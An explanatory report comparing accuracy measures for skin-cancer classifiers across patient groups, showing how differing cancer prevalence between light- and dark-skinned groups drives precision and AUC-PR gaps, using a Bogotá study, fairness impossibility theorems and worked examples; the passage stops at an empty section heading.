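# Comparing skin-cancer AI across patient groups: why accuracy measures disagree and which to report

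## How a skin-cancer classifier is scored, and for which patients

A skin-cancer classifier is a program that takes a picture or other reading of a mark on the skin and returns a number. The higher the number, the more likely the mark is cancer. Doctors call any mark like this a lesion, harmless or not. To test a classifier, researchers run it on lesions whose diagnosis they already know, ideally from a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. They then report how often the classifier was right.

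Researchers, regulators and health services also ask whether a classifier is right as often for people with dark skin as for people with light skin, or for women as for men. The answer can depend on the measure of accuracy, because the same classifier, tested on the same pictures of the same patients, can score equally for two groups on one measure and very differently on another.

Most skin cancers are basal cell or squamous cell carcinomas, which doctors usually cure by removing them. Melanoma, which grows from the skin's pigment cells, is far more dangerous. Invasive melanoma makes up only 1% of US skin cancer cases but causes most skin cancer deaths, with 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths expected in 2026, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. Much of the case for classifiers is that they could help doctors find melanoma early, since nearly everyone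 survives a melanoma that is removed before it spreads.

### From a picture to a call

Most classifiers work from photographs. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that analyse dermoscopic, clinical and smartphone images. A dermoscope is a lit magnifier that shows pigment patterns, blood vessels and margins the naked eye misses. A clinical image is an ordinary photograph of the skin. Instead of taking a picture, a few devices shine light into the lesion and measure what scatters back. Early programs measured features engineers chose by hand, such as asymmetry or a ragged border. Current ones mostly learn features from large collections of labelled images.

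Whatever inputs it uses, the classifier gives each lesion a score, often between 0 and 1. Someone, usually the manufacturer, chooses a decision threshold. The program calls a lesion positive (suspicious) if its score is at or above the threshold, and negative otherwise. With a threshold of 0.30, a patient whose lesion scores 0.31 is sent to a dermatologist, while one whose lesion scores 0.29 may be sent home, even though the scores are nearly equal. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

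Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 lesions, of which 200 are cancers. The prevalence, meaning the share of cancers in this set, is 20%. Sorting the lesions by diagnosis and by call gives what statisticians call a confusion table:

| | Positive call | Negative call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight out of it, and they differ in which total they divide by.

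- Sensitivity, also called recall, divides along the cancer row: 180 of 200, or 90%. The other 20 are missed cancers.
- Specificity divides along the benign row: 680 of 800, or 85%. The remaining 15% is the false positive rate.
- Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, divides down the column of positive calls: 180 of 300, or 60%.
- Negative predictive value divides down the column of negative calls: 680 of 700, or about 97%.

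The row measures, sensitivity and specificity, are calculated among patients with the same diagnosis, which nobody knows at the time of the test. Column measures such as precision are calculated among patients who received the same call, which the patient and doctor do know. High sensitivity matters to a woman with melanoma because it makes the classifier more likely to detect it. After a positive call, a woman wants to know the precision, which is the proportion of positive calls that are cancer. Each column includes both cancers and benign lesions, so precision changes with the prevalence of cancer even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

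Plain accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, is 860 of 1,000 here, or 86%. This measure can make a classifier look better than it is, since a program that called every lesion benign would score 80% without finding any cancer. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 87.5% for the classifier in the table and 50% for the program that calls every lesion benign.

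### Measures that need no threshold

All of these numbers change if the manufacturer moves the threshold. To judge the scores themselves, researchers move the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, plot the results as a curve and measure the area under it. This five-lesion example shows how the two usual areas work. The last two columns give the sensitivity and precision when the threshold is set at each row's score.

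| Score | Diagnosis | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Cancer | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.7 | Benign | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.6 | Benign | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.4 | Cancer | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.2 | Benign | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. The area under it, AUC-ROC, equals the chance that a random cancer scores higher than a random benign lesion, so one can calculate it as the share of cancer-benign pairs in which the cancer scores higher. Suppose there are two cancers and three benign lesions, which make six pairs. If the cancer at 0.9 scores higher than all three benign lesions and the cancer at 0.4 scores higher than only one, the cancer scores higher in four of the six pairs, and the AUC-ROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

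AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. The usual way to compute it is to lower the threshold, record the precision each time another cancer is picked up, and average those values. Here the precision is 1 at the first cancer and 0.5 at the second, so AUC-PR is 0.75. Over a large set, random guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the prevalence. The baseline is therefore about 0.4 with two cancers in five lesions, and 0.02 in a set with 2% cancers.

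Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, not their size, so a classifier can have a large area and still classify patients badly at a given threshold. If all five scores were halved, neither area would change, but a threshold of 0.5, which previously detected one of the two cancers, would detect none.

### Which patients

Fairness studies compute one of these measures separately for each patient group and report the group gap, which is the difference between two groups or between the best and worst of several. They usually group patients by sex, age or skin type.

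Nearly everyone classifies skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. Type I is very pale skin that burns and does not tan, while type VI is deeply pigmented skin that hardly ever burns. Researchers use the scale as a label for skin tone, although it was not designed for that, and the label often comes from someone looking at a photograph, which adds errors. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024) reviewed 54 public image collections in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* and found that only three recorded skin type. One of these, PAD-UFES-20, had a single image of type VI skin.

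Cancer registries record race and ethnicity but not skin type, so their population figures can't be broken down by skin type. Race and ethnicity are not interchangeable with skin type, since people of one ethnicity can have quite different skin, as Alipour and colleagues point out.

Those figures vary enormously. For the United States as a whole, the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* gives 22.3 new melanomas per 100,000 people a year. Okobi, Abreo and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival*, broke national registry data down by group:

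| Group | New melanomas per 100,000 people, 2021 | Five-year relative survival |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30.2 | 93.2% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 8.8 | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 4.9 | 84.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.2 | 78.5% |
| Black | 0.9 | 67.6% |

Relative survival compares the survival of patients with that of similar people who do not have the cancer. The figure for Black patients is based on few cases, and its confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) is 64.5% to 70.5%. Even 70.5% is far below the figure for any other group. About 1 in 33 White people, 1 in 200 Hispanic people and 1 in 1,000 Black people get melanoma in their lifetime, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer*.

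The survival gap between White and Black patients is not obviously closing. In the American Cancer Society's 2026 figures, five-year survival among White patients rose from 82% in the mid-1970s to 95% for diagnoses in 2015 to 2021. Among Black patients, it was 76% in the mid-1990s, with a wide margin of error, and is now 70%.

Late diagnosis explains much of this. *From Excision to Immunity* (2026), a review of melanoma treatment, reports that 55% of Black patients have localized disease at diagnosis, meaning the cancer has not left its original site, compared with 86% of White patients. The cancer has already spread to distant parts of the body in 20% of Black patients and 4% of White patients. According to the National Cancer Institute, five-year survival falls from 100% for localized melanoma to 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% after distant spread.

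Applying those national survival rates to each group's mix of stages, and counting everyone between localized and distant as regional, gives an expected survival of about 95% for White patients and 81% for Black patients. Late diagnosis would then account for roughly 14 of the 25 percentage points between them. The inputs come from different years, so the split is only approximate, but stage clearly doesn't explain the whole gap. *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*, which covers diagnoses from 2001 to 2014, puts survival at 85.8% even for localized disease. Tumour type is probably one reason. Acral melanoma, which grows on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, and mucosal melanoma, which grows on the body's moist linings, are the most common kinds in African American and Asian patients, and both have a worse outlook. A classifier that flags melanomas sooner can reduce only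 the part of the gap caused by late diagnosis.

Other groups show a milder version of the pattern. *Melanoma Disparities in Hispanic Populations* (2025) reports that Hispanic people in the United States get melanoma less often but are diagnosed later. *Disparities in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnosis and Survival* (2025) summarizes a registry analysis by Qian and colleagues, in which 18.6% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients had regional or distant disease at diagnosis, compared with 12.6% of White patients.

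Melanoma risk also varies by sex and age. The American Cancer Society estimates that among non-Hispanic White people, 1 in 158 women and 1 in 248 men get melanoma before age 50. Between ages 65 and 84, men have the higher risk, at 1 in 41 compared with 1 in 83 for women. Test sets of younger and older patients will therefore differ in how many melanomas they contain and in whether more of those melanomas are in men or women.

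Racial differences in melanoma incidence and survival explain why people argue so much about which measure to use. Melanoma is more than thirty times as common among White Americans as among Black Americans, but multiplying each group's incidence by the share of its patients who do not survive five years reduces the ratio to about seven. Someone worried about needless biopsies in people who rarely get melanoma will look at precision, while someone worried about melanomas that doctors already find too late will look at sensitivity. They may reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

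Population figures are an imperfect guide to how often a classifier will be shown a cancer. Incidence is the number of cancers per head of population, whereas prevalence is the number per lesion examined, which depends on who comes to the clinic and which lesions the doctor chooses to photograph. The population figures also leave out the carcinomas, which US doctors do not have to report to cancer registries.

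### Classifiers against dermatologists in 2026

The choice of measure also determines whether classifiers or doctors come out ahead when researchers compare them. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs with 652 physicians on a bank of 1,117 cases. Luc Thomas, the senior author, told the HMP Global Learning Network that earlier comparisons had been "kind of unfair to human beings", so this one went beyond melanomas and moles to include rare tumours and lookalikes. The strongest program was a version of PanDerm, which Yan, Yu and colleagues had trained on more than two million skin images (*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 2025). Choosing among nine diagnostic categories from dermoscopic images alone, it was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.2%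 for physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience, 59.1% for those with less than one year, and 56.7% for an older neural network. PanDerm's accuracy fell to 66.3% when it was also given clinical photographs and patient details.

The order changed on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports an AUC-ROC of 0.91 for the image-only PanDerm, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, and a specificity of 94% against 65%. The most experienced physicians still had the best sensitivity. PanDerm's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, so its sensitivity must have been about 70%. Although PanDerm had the best AUC-ROC, it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions at the threshold used.

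The study can settle little about skin type. McNulty (2026) reports in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* that most of the patients were of European origin and few had dark skin. The one hint is that a disproportionate number of the malignant lesions missed by both versions of PanDerm seemed to be acral. Anriot and colleagues suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas for a program to learn from.

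## Precision and the share of cancers in each group

*Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers in a small study in Bogotá, Colombia. Precision was far lower on darker skin than on lighter skin, while sensitivity and specificity differed much less. The paper attributes the gap in precision to racial bias in the training images, which may explain some of it. But cancers made up 74% of the lesions on lighter skin and only 33% of those on darker skin, and that difference alone would produce most of the gap.

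### The Bogotá test

The classifiers were trained on HAM10000, a widely used public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Austria and Australia. Morales-Forero and colleagues merged its seven lesion types into two classes, malignant and benign. The malignant class included melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun damage that can turn into cancer. The benign class included moles and other keratoses. HAM10000 does not record skin type, but in earlier work the same group estimated the share of darker skin at about 5%.

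The researchers trained five standard image-recognition networks: ResNet50, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2B0 and VGG16. All are fairly old designs, and the researchers acknowledge that none is state of the art. To add variety, they rotated and rescaled the training images and changed the lighting. They decided against artificially darkening the skin, because they thought the results would lack the textures and pigment patterns of real dark skin.

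The test images came from dermatology consultations and outreach campaigns in Bogotá. The reported number of images varies. The paper's introduction gives 167, but its results cover 165, as does the specialist thesis behind the project, Sánchez Zapata and Jaramillo Arboleda's *Características operativas de una prueba diagnóstica* (2024). Jaramillo Arboleda, Sanchez Zapata and colleagues (2025) released 151 to the public in *BOSQUE Test set*. Of the 165 lesions, 107 were on lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and 58 on darker skin (types IV to VI).

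ResNet50 did best overall. Its precision was 0.897 on lighter skin and 0.484 on darker skin. Its sensitivity was 0.886 on lighter skin and 0.789 on darker skin, and its specificity was 0.714 and 0.590. The researchers reported neither the sensitivity gap nor the specificity gap as statistically significant.

The results table gives rates rather than counts, but with groups this small one can work backwards. Suppose the lighter group contains c cancers. ResNet50 then found 0.886 × c of them and raised false alarms on 0.286 × (107 − c) benign lesions. For its precision to be 0.897, c has to be about 79, which leaves 28 benign lesions. The same sum for darker skin gives 19 cancers and 39 benign lesions. These totals also fit the precision, specificity and accuracy of the other four networks, so the whole experiment fits in one table:

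| Network | Cancers found, lighter (of 79) | Cancers found, darker (of 19) | Benign cleared, lighter (of 28) | Benign cleared, darker (of 39) | Precision, lighter | Precision, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 70 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 0.897 | 0.484 |
| DenseNet121 | 75 | 17 | 11 | 15 | 0.815 | 0.415 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 0.835 | 0.400 |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 67 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 0.798 | 0.341 |
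| VGG16 | 77 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.755 | 0.316 |

The counts, and all the figures derived from them below, were calculated for this report from the published rates. Morales-Forero and colleagues did not report them.

VGG16 was close to useless on darker skin. It classified 57 of the 58 lesions as malignant, including every benign one, and the one lesion it classified as benign was a cancer.

### False alarms and missed cancers

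Precision is calculated only from the lesions a network flags as cancerous, so it doesn't count missed cancers. The paper's introduction is therefore wrong to infer from the networks' lower precision on darker skin that "they are more likely to misclassify cancerous lesions as benign". ResNet50's precision of 0.484 on darker skin means that 16 of the 31 lesions it flagged were harmless. These false alarms harm patients by leading to unnecessary biopsies.

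ResNet50 missed a larger share of the cancers on darker skin, 4 of 19 (21%) against 9 of 79 (11%) on lighter skin. The researchers feared this pattern, but the darker-skin figure is based on only four missed lesions. The introduction also states that sensitivity fell on darker skin in all five networks, but it fell in only four. MobileNetV2 was slightly better at detecting cancers on darker skin, where it missed 1 of 19 (a sensitivity of 0.947) against 8 of 79 on lighter skin (0.899), even though its precision on darker skin was less than half as high.

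Negative predictive value is the share of benign classifications that are correct. For ResNet50, it was 69% on lighter skin (20 of 29) and 85% on darker skin (23 of 27). On this measure alone, ResNet50 would appear to favour patients with darker skin.

### How prevalence enters precision

Precision moves with prevalence according to a short formula. Take a group of N lesions and write p for the prevalence, s for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate (one minus the specificity). The group contains p × N cancers, of which the classifier flags s × p × N. It also contains (1 − p) × N benign lesions, of which it flags f × (1 − p) × N. Precision is the flagged cancers divided by everything flagged, and N cancels:

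precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

For ResNet50 on lighter skin, s × p is 0.886 × 0.738, or 0.654, and f × (1 − p) is 0.286 × 0.262, or 0.075. Dividing 0.654 by their total, 0.729, gives back the precision of 0.897.

Odds make the structure easier to see. Dividing the flagged cancers by the false alarms gives

flagged cancers / false alarms = p / (1 − p) × s / f

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds that a lesion is cancer before anyone runs the classifier, and it depends only on which lesions are in the group. The other factor, s / f, is the positive likelihood ratio. A positive call multiplies those odds by this ratio, so the ratio measures how informative positive calls are.

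The odds of cancer on lighter skin were 79 to 28, or 2.82, before classification, and a positive call from ResNet50 multiplied them by 3.10. The odds on darker skin were 19 to 39, or 0.49, and a positive call multiplied them by 1.92. After a positive call, the odds of cancer were therefore 9.3 times higher on lighter skin. The difference in prevalence accounts for a factor of 5.8, and the classifier's weaker performance on darker skin accounts for a factor of 1.6.

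A difference in prevalence alone can produce a large precision gap. A program that called every lesion malignant, without using the image, would have a precision equal to the prevalence, because its positive calls would include all the cancers and all the benign lesions. In Bogotá its precision would be 0.738 on lighter skin and 0.328 on darker skin, a gap of 41 percentage points, the same as ResNet50's.

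The same effect appears between the study's two test sets. On held-out HAM10000 images, ResNet50 had a sensitivity of 0.994 and a specificity of 0.670. In Bogotá both were lower, at 0.867 and 0.642, but precision rose from 0.751 to 0.780. The HAM10000 rates are consistent with a test set in which half the lesions were cancers, compared with 59% in Bogotá. This larger share of cancers raised precision by more than the drop in sensitivity and specificity lowered it.

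### Both groups at the same prevalence

One can remove the effect of prevalence from the comparison by keeping each group's sensitivity and specificity and calculating what its precision would be if both groups had the same share of cancers. Statisticians call this standardising. The result depends somewhat on the share chosen.

ResNet50's precision is 0.897 on lighter skin, where 74% of cases are cancers, and 0.484 on darker skin, where 33% are. If 74% of cases in both groups were cancers, precision on darker skin would be 0.844, and the gap would shrink from 41 points to 5. If 33% were cancers in both, precision on lighter skin would be 0.602, and the gap would be 12 points. The difference in cancer prevalence therefore accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the reported gap, and the classifier's lower sensitivity and specificity on darker skin account for the rest.

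For the other networks even less is left over:

| Network | Precision gap as reported | Gap with 33% cancers in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| VGG16 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

DenseNet121 is the clearest case. Its specificity was almost identical in the two groups and its sensitivity differed by five percentage points, so nearly all of its 40-point gap in precision comes from the difference in the share of lesions that were cancers.

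Standardising the share of cancers can also reverse a result. In the reported figures, when ResNet50 classified a lesion as non-cancerous, it was correct 85% of the time on darker skin and 69% on lighter skin. If 33% of the lesions in each group were cancers, the figure for lighter skin would rise to 93%, and the model would do worse on darker skin by this measure too.

A difference between the groups remains after the correction, and it mostly favors lighter skin. Specificity was lower on darker skin in all five networks, and sensitivity was lower in four. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the networks were trained on the same images and tested on the same 165 lesions. If a few benign lesions on darker skin happened to be hard to classify, all five networks would tend to get them wrong.

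Standardising assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same if the share of cancers changed, but they might not. If the extra cancers among the lighter-skinned patients were large and obvious, for example, a group with fewer of them would also have a lower sensitivity. Neither group's share of cancers resembles that in ordinary practice, either. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are cancers, the same sensitivities and specificities would give ResNet50 a precision of 6% on lighter skin and 4% on darker skin.

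The 74% and 33% describe the lesions in the collection and are poor evidence of how common skin cancer is in Bogotá. Sánchez Zapata and Jaramillo Arboleda seem to have had a similar point in mind when they listed the distribution of skin diseases in their thesis, alongside skin type, among the things to consider before using a classifier on a new population.

Other test collections differ a good deal in this respect. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Diverse Dermatology Images, which was designed to compare skin tones, malignant lesions appear in 23.6% of images of the lightest skin (types I and II) and 23.2% of images of the darkest (types V and VI). Precision is a reasonable way to compare those two groups, but it is less suitable for comparing them with types III and IV, where the share is 30.7%. A classifier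 with ResNet50's lighter-skin sensitivity and specificity in every group would have a precision of about 0.58 for types III and IV and 0.48 or 0.49 for the other two groups, so it might seem to work better for people with medium skin.

The malignant share declines more steadily in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* that it falls from 15.4% for type I to 9.6% for types V and VI. The same hypothetical classifier would have a precision of 0.36 for type I and 0.25 for type VI. Lu and colleagues warn that when prevalence differs like this, a statistical parity measure without the clinical context may mislead people who use it to make decisions.

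### The case for auditing outcomes

The Bogotá paper's main argument is a good one and doesn't depend on precision. A network learns from examples, so it may need more images of a group than it gets from a representative collection, meaning one that contains each group in the same proportion as the population. Researchers often defend training collections as representative, and HAM10000 arguably is. It has about twenty images of lighter skin for every image of darker skin, and the literature that Morales-Forero and colleagues cite puts the ratio of melanoma cases at about 22 to 1. But one image in twenty may not be enough for a network to learn what cancer looks like on dark skin.

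The researchers propose to judge representativeness by the classifier's results instead. For any measure, an auditor subtracts the classifier's overall value from its value in one group. ResNet50's overall precision was 0.780, and the difference was +0.118 for lighter skin and −0.296 for darker skin. Experts decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and a classifier that exceeds it in a group fails for that group, even if its overall figures look fine. The researchers intend this as a check on a finished classifier and advise against training a network to eliminate the differences, because it could overfit to a particular subgroup.

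VGG16, trained on HAM10000, flagged every benign lesion on darker skin in Bogotá. Studying the make-up of HAM10000 would not have revealed this; the researchers had to test the network on those patients. They could not have done the audit on HAM10000 itself because it has no skin-type labels.

An audit of precision will flag any group with fewer cancers than average, even if the classifier works equally well for everyone. Sensitivity and specificity would have been sound choices here, and the paper picks them when it first explains the method, using the example of a test for a disease.

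The study also can't establish that HAM10000 caused the remaining differences. The disparity appeared in all five networks, which Morales-Forero and colleagues take as a sign that the fault lies in the training data rather than in the design of any one network. But all five also shared a test set in which the share of cancers was more than twice as high in one group as in the other. That difference would produce a precision gap in every network, regardless of training. Showing that the training images were responsible would require a comparison, for instance with the same networks trained on a more varied collection. ResNet50 also performed worse on the Bogotá data even for lighter skin, with a sensitivity of 0.886, compared with 0.994 on HAM10000.

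### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to fix ResNet50 so that sensitivity, specificity and precision were each the same for both groups. With these patients that is practically impossible, and the reason is in the precision formula. Solving it for the false positive rate gives

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × s

Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, only p / (1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side, so groups with different prevalence must have different false positive rates.

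ResNet50 reaches a precision of 0.897 on lighter skin. To match that on darker skin, with sensitivity at 0.886 in both groups, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 on darker skin, compared with 0.286 on lighter skin. It could then wrongly flag only about 2 of the 39 benign lesions on darker skin, whereas it actually flagged 16. Specificity would be far higher on darker skin, and patients with lighter skin could fairly complain that their false alarm rate was more than five times as high.

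Holding the false positive rate at 0.286 in both groups doesn't equalize precision either. Even a network that found every cancer on darker skin would reach a precision of only 0.63 there. Allowing more false positives on lighter skin wouldn't close the gap. With sensitivity at 0.886, precision on lighter skin would still be 0.71 if the network flagged every benign lesion. Franco and colleagues would reject such a fix anyway. Their audit counts a smaller gap as an improvement only if the classifier's overall performance stays within a preset margin, because a gap can close by harming the patients whom the classifier used to serve well.

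The exception is a classifier with no false positives. Its precision is 1 in every group, whatever the prevalence, and its sensitivity can also be equal across groups, even if it misses some cancers. No skin classifier comes close to eliminating false positives without missing a great many cancers.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that makes it, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing precision. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended,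 so a program with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. The Bogotá result is nearly the reverse, because precision differs enormously between groups even though error rates differ only modestly.

A related theorem applies to risk scores before anyone sets a threshold. Scores are calibrated when they match the observed frequency of cancer, so about 30% of lesions with a score of 0.3 should be cancers. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, cancers have the same average score in both groups, and benign lesions have the same average score in both groups. They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal prevalence or the classifier predicts perfectly.

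The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of cancers in it, so the average score equals the prevalence p. That average is also made up of the cancers' average score, y, and the benign lesions' average score, x, in proportion to their numbers:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with the same x and y but different p can both satisfy this only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

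In Bogotá, a calibrated classifier that gave cancers an average score of 0.8 in both groups would have to give benign lesions an average of 0.56 on lighter skin and 0.10 on darker skin. Harmless moles would score much higher on lighter skin only because a larger share of the lighter-skinned patients in the collection had cancer.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result also holds for yes-or-no classifiers if the two scores are the share of cancers among positive calls and the share among negative calls. This version rules out the exception for a classifier with no false alarms, because negative calls must now be equally reliable in both groups too. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of dermatologists as well as to a network. Kleinberg and colleagues give medical tests for conditions that vary widely in frequency between groups as one example of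 where it matters.

The theorems rule out equality on all the measures together, but they don't require a classifier to be worse for one group on both sensitivity and specificity, as ResNet50 was. Unequal prevalence tends to push the two in opposite directions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher prevalence has more false positives and fewer missed cases. In Bogotá, the lighter-skinned group had the higher prevalence, but it had fewer false positives as well as fewer missed cancers. The impossibility results don't explain that pattern, though chance, harder images or poor training on dark skin might.

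### Near-equality, and longer lists of measures

In practice, the measures do not need to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that keep two groups within a set tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of zero, solutions exist only when prevalence is equal. There are many solutions with a tolerance of five percentage points if the groups' prevalences are less than about 20 points apart. The researchers say that prevalence differences of 10 to 15 points are common in real data.

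The share of cancers differs by 41 points between the Bogotá groups. With sensitivity near 0.9, all three measures could stay within five points of each other only if the network wrongly flagged no more than about 4% of the benign lesions on darker skin, but ResNet50 wrongly flagged 41% of them.

Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for selections of people that would meet all the limits. In a diabetes dataset from Bangladesh, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, a difference much like Bogotá's. The search found suitable selections only when they included just 5% to 10% of the patients. Such small selections would be of little use for finding disease, since well over half of the patients had it. The searches also used everyone's true outcome, which a classifier would not have. They therefore show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a classifier could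 find it from the pictures.

The 20-point rule is also less reassuring for skin cancer than it looks, because Bell and colleagues found the most room to meet the limits when both prevalences were near 50%. In US employment data, with prevalences between 42% and 50% across racial groups, selections of every size could meet the limits. For one outcome on Ukraine's school-leaving exams, with a prevalence of 4.3% among female students and 10.7% among male students, no selection of any size did, although the groups were only six points apart. Chouldechova's identity uses the ratio of the odds, and when prevalence is low, a difference of a few points can produce a large ratio. If 2% of the lesions on darker skin and 8% of those on lighter skin at a clinic are cancers, the ratio is 4.3, not far below Bogotá's 5.8.

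Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail one that isn't on it, even when prevalence is equal. The theorem's generality limits its usefulness to a clinic. Photographs of dark and light skin differ by definition, so a model will always fail some criterion, but that criterion may be irrelevant to patients, such as the average brightness of the image.

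## What the area under the precision-recall curve rewards

AUC-PR needs no decision threshold, but like precision it depends on prevalence. In Bogotá, ResNet50's AUC-PR was 0.949 on lighter skin and 0.749 on darker skin. Morales-Forero and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the network struggled to balance precision and sensitivity on darker skin. That may be partly right, but scoring lesions at random would also have produced a lower AUC-PR on darker skin, about 0.33 compared with 0.74 on lighter skin.

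### How the curve is built

As the threshold drops past the lesions one at a time, each cancer raises sensitivity by the same amount, which is 1/19 for the darker-skinned group in Bogotá. Each benign lesion lowers precision and leaves sensitivity unchanged. The five-lesion example uses average precision, the usual estimate of the area.

The precision-recall curve starts high or low depending on whether the top-scoring lesions are cancers. It always ends at a precision equal to the prevalence, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows, because the lowest threshold flags every lesion.

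Random scores give a flat curve. If a program flags a tenth of the lesions at random, it catches about a tenth of the cancers and a tenth of the benign lesions, so the share of cancers among the flagged lesions (the precision) is the same as in the whole group. This holds whatever fraction it flags, so precision equals the prevalence at every sensitivity, and the area under the curve equals the prevalence too.

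In a small group, random ordering scores slightly above the prevalence on average, because a single cancer ranked first by chance raises the score a lot. Averaged over every possible order of 19 cancers and 39 benign lesions, average precision is 0.37, compared with a prevalence of 0.33. EfficientNetV2B0 scored 0.372 on darker skin, so it ranked those lesions about as well as random ordering would have.

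Even the worst possible ranking has an area under the precision-recall curve above zero. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) derives the minimum score, which depends mainly on prevalence. By its formula, a network that ranked every benign lesion above every cancer would score 0.53 on lighter skin in Bogotá and 0.19 on darker skin. VGG16 scored 0.496 on darker skin, below the minimum for lighter skin.

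Morales-Forero and colleagues report that ResNet50's AUC-PR gap is statistically significant (p < 0.001). But they tested whether the two areas are equal, and with these prevalences the areas would differ even if the scores were random.

### The same scores at two prevalences

Suppose a classifier gives each lesion in two patient groups a high, medium or low score. In both groups, 60% of cancers score high, 30% medium and 10% low, while 10% of benign lesions score high, 30% medium and 60% low. Each group has 100 cancers, but the first has 100 benign lesions and the second has 900.

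| Lesions flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60% | 10% | 60 of 70 (0.86) | 60 of 150 (0.40) |
| High and medium | 90% | 40% | 90 of 130 (0.69) | 90 of 450 (0.20) |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 of 200 (0.50) | 100 of 1,000 (0.10) |

AUC-PR weights each precision by the sensitivity gained at that step:

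- First group: 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77
- Second group: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.31

AUC-ROC is 0.825 in both groups, counting ties as half, so the classifier separates cancers from benign lesions equally well in each. Yet its AUC-PR is more than twice as high in the first group. A simulated comparison in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar result, with average precision of 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%. The guide recommends always reporting prevalence alongside the score.

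DenseNet121 came close to this situation in Bogotá. Its AUC-ROC was almost the same on lighter and darker skin (0.823 and 0.810), but its AUC-PR was 0.916 on lighter skin and 0.740 on darker skin.

In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing patient groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) conclude that areas under precision-recall curves can't be meaningfully compared between groups with different prevalence. They tested a classifier on ISIC 2020, a public collection of skin-lesion images. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because of prevalence, but they found no significant differences in AUC-ROC.

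### Correcting for prevalence

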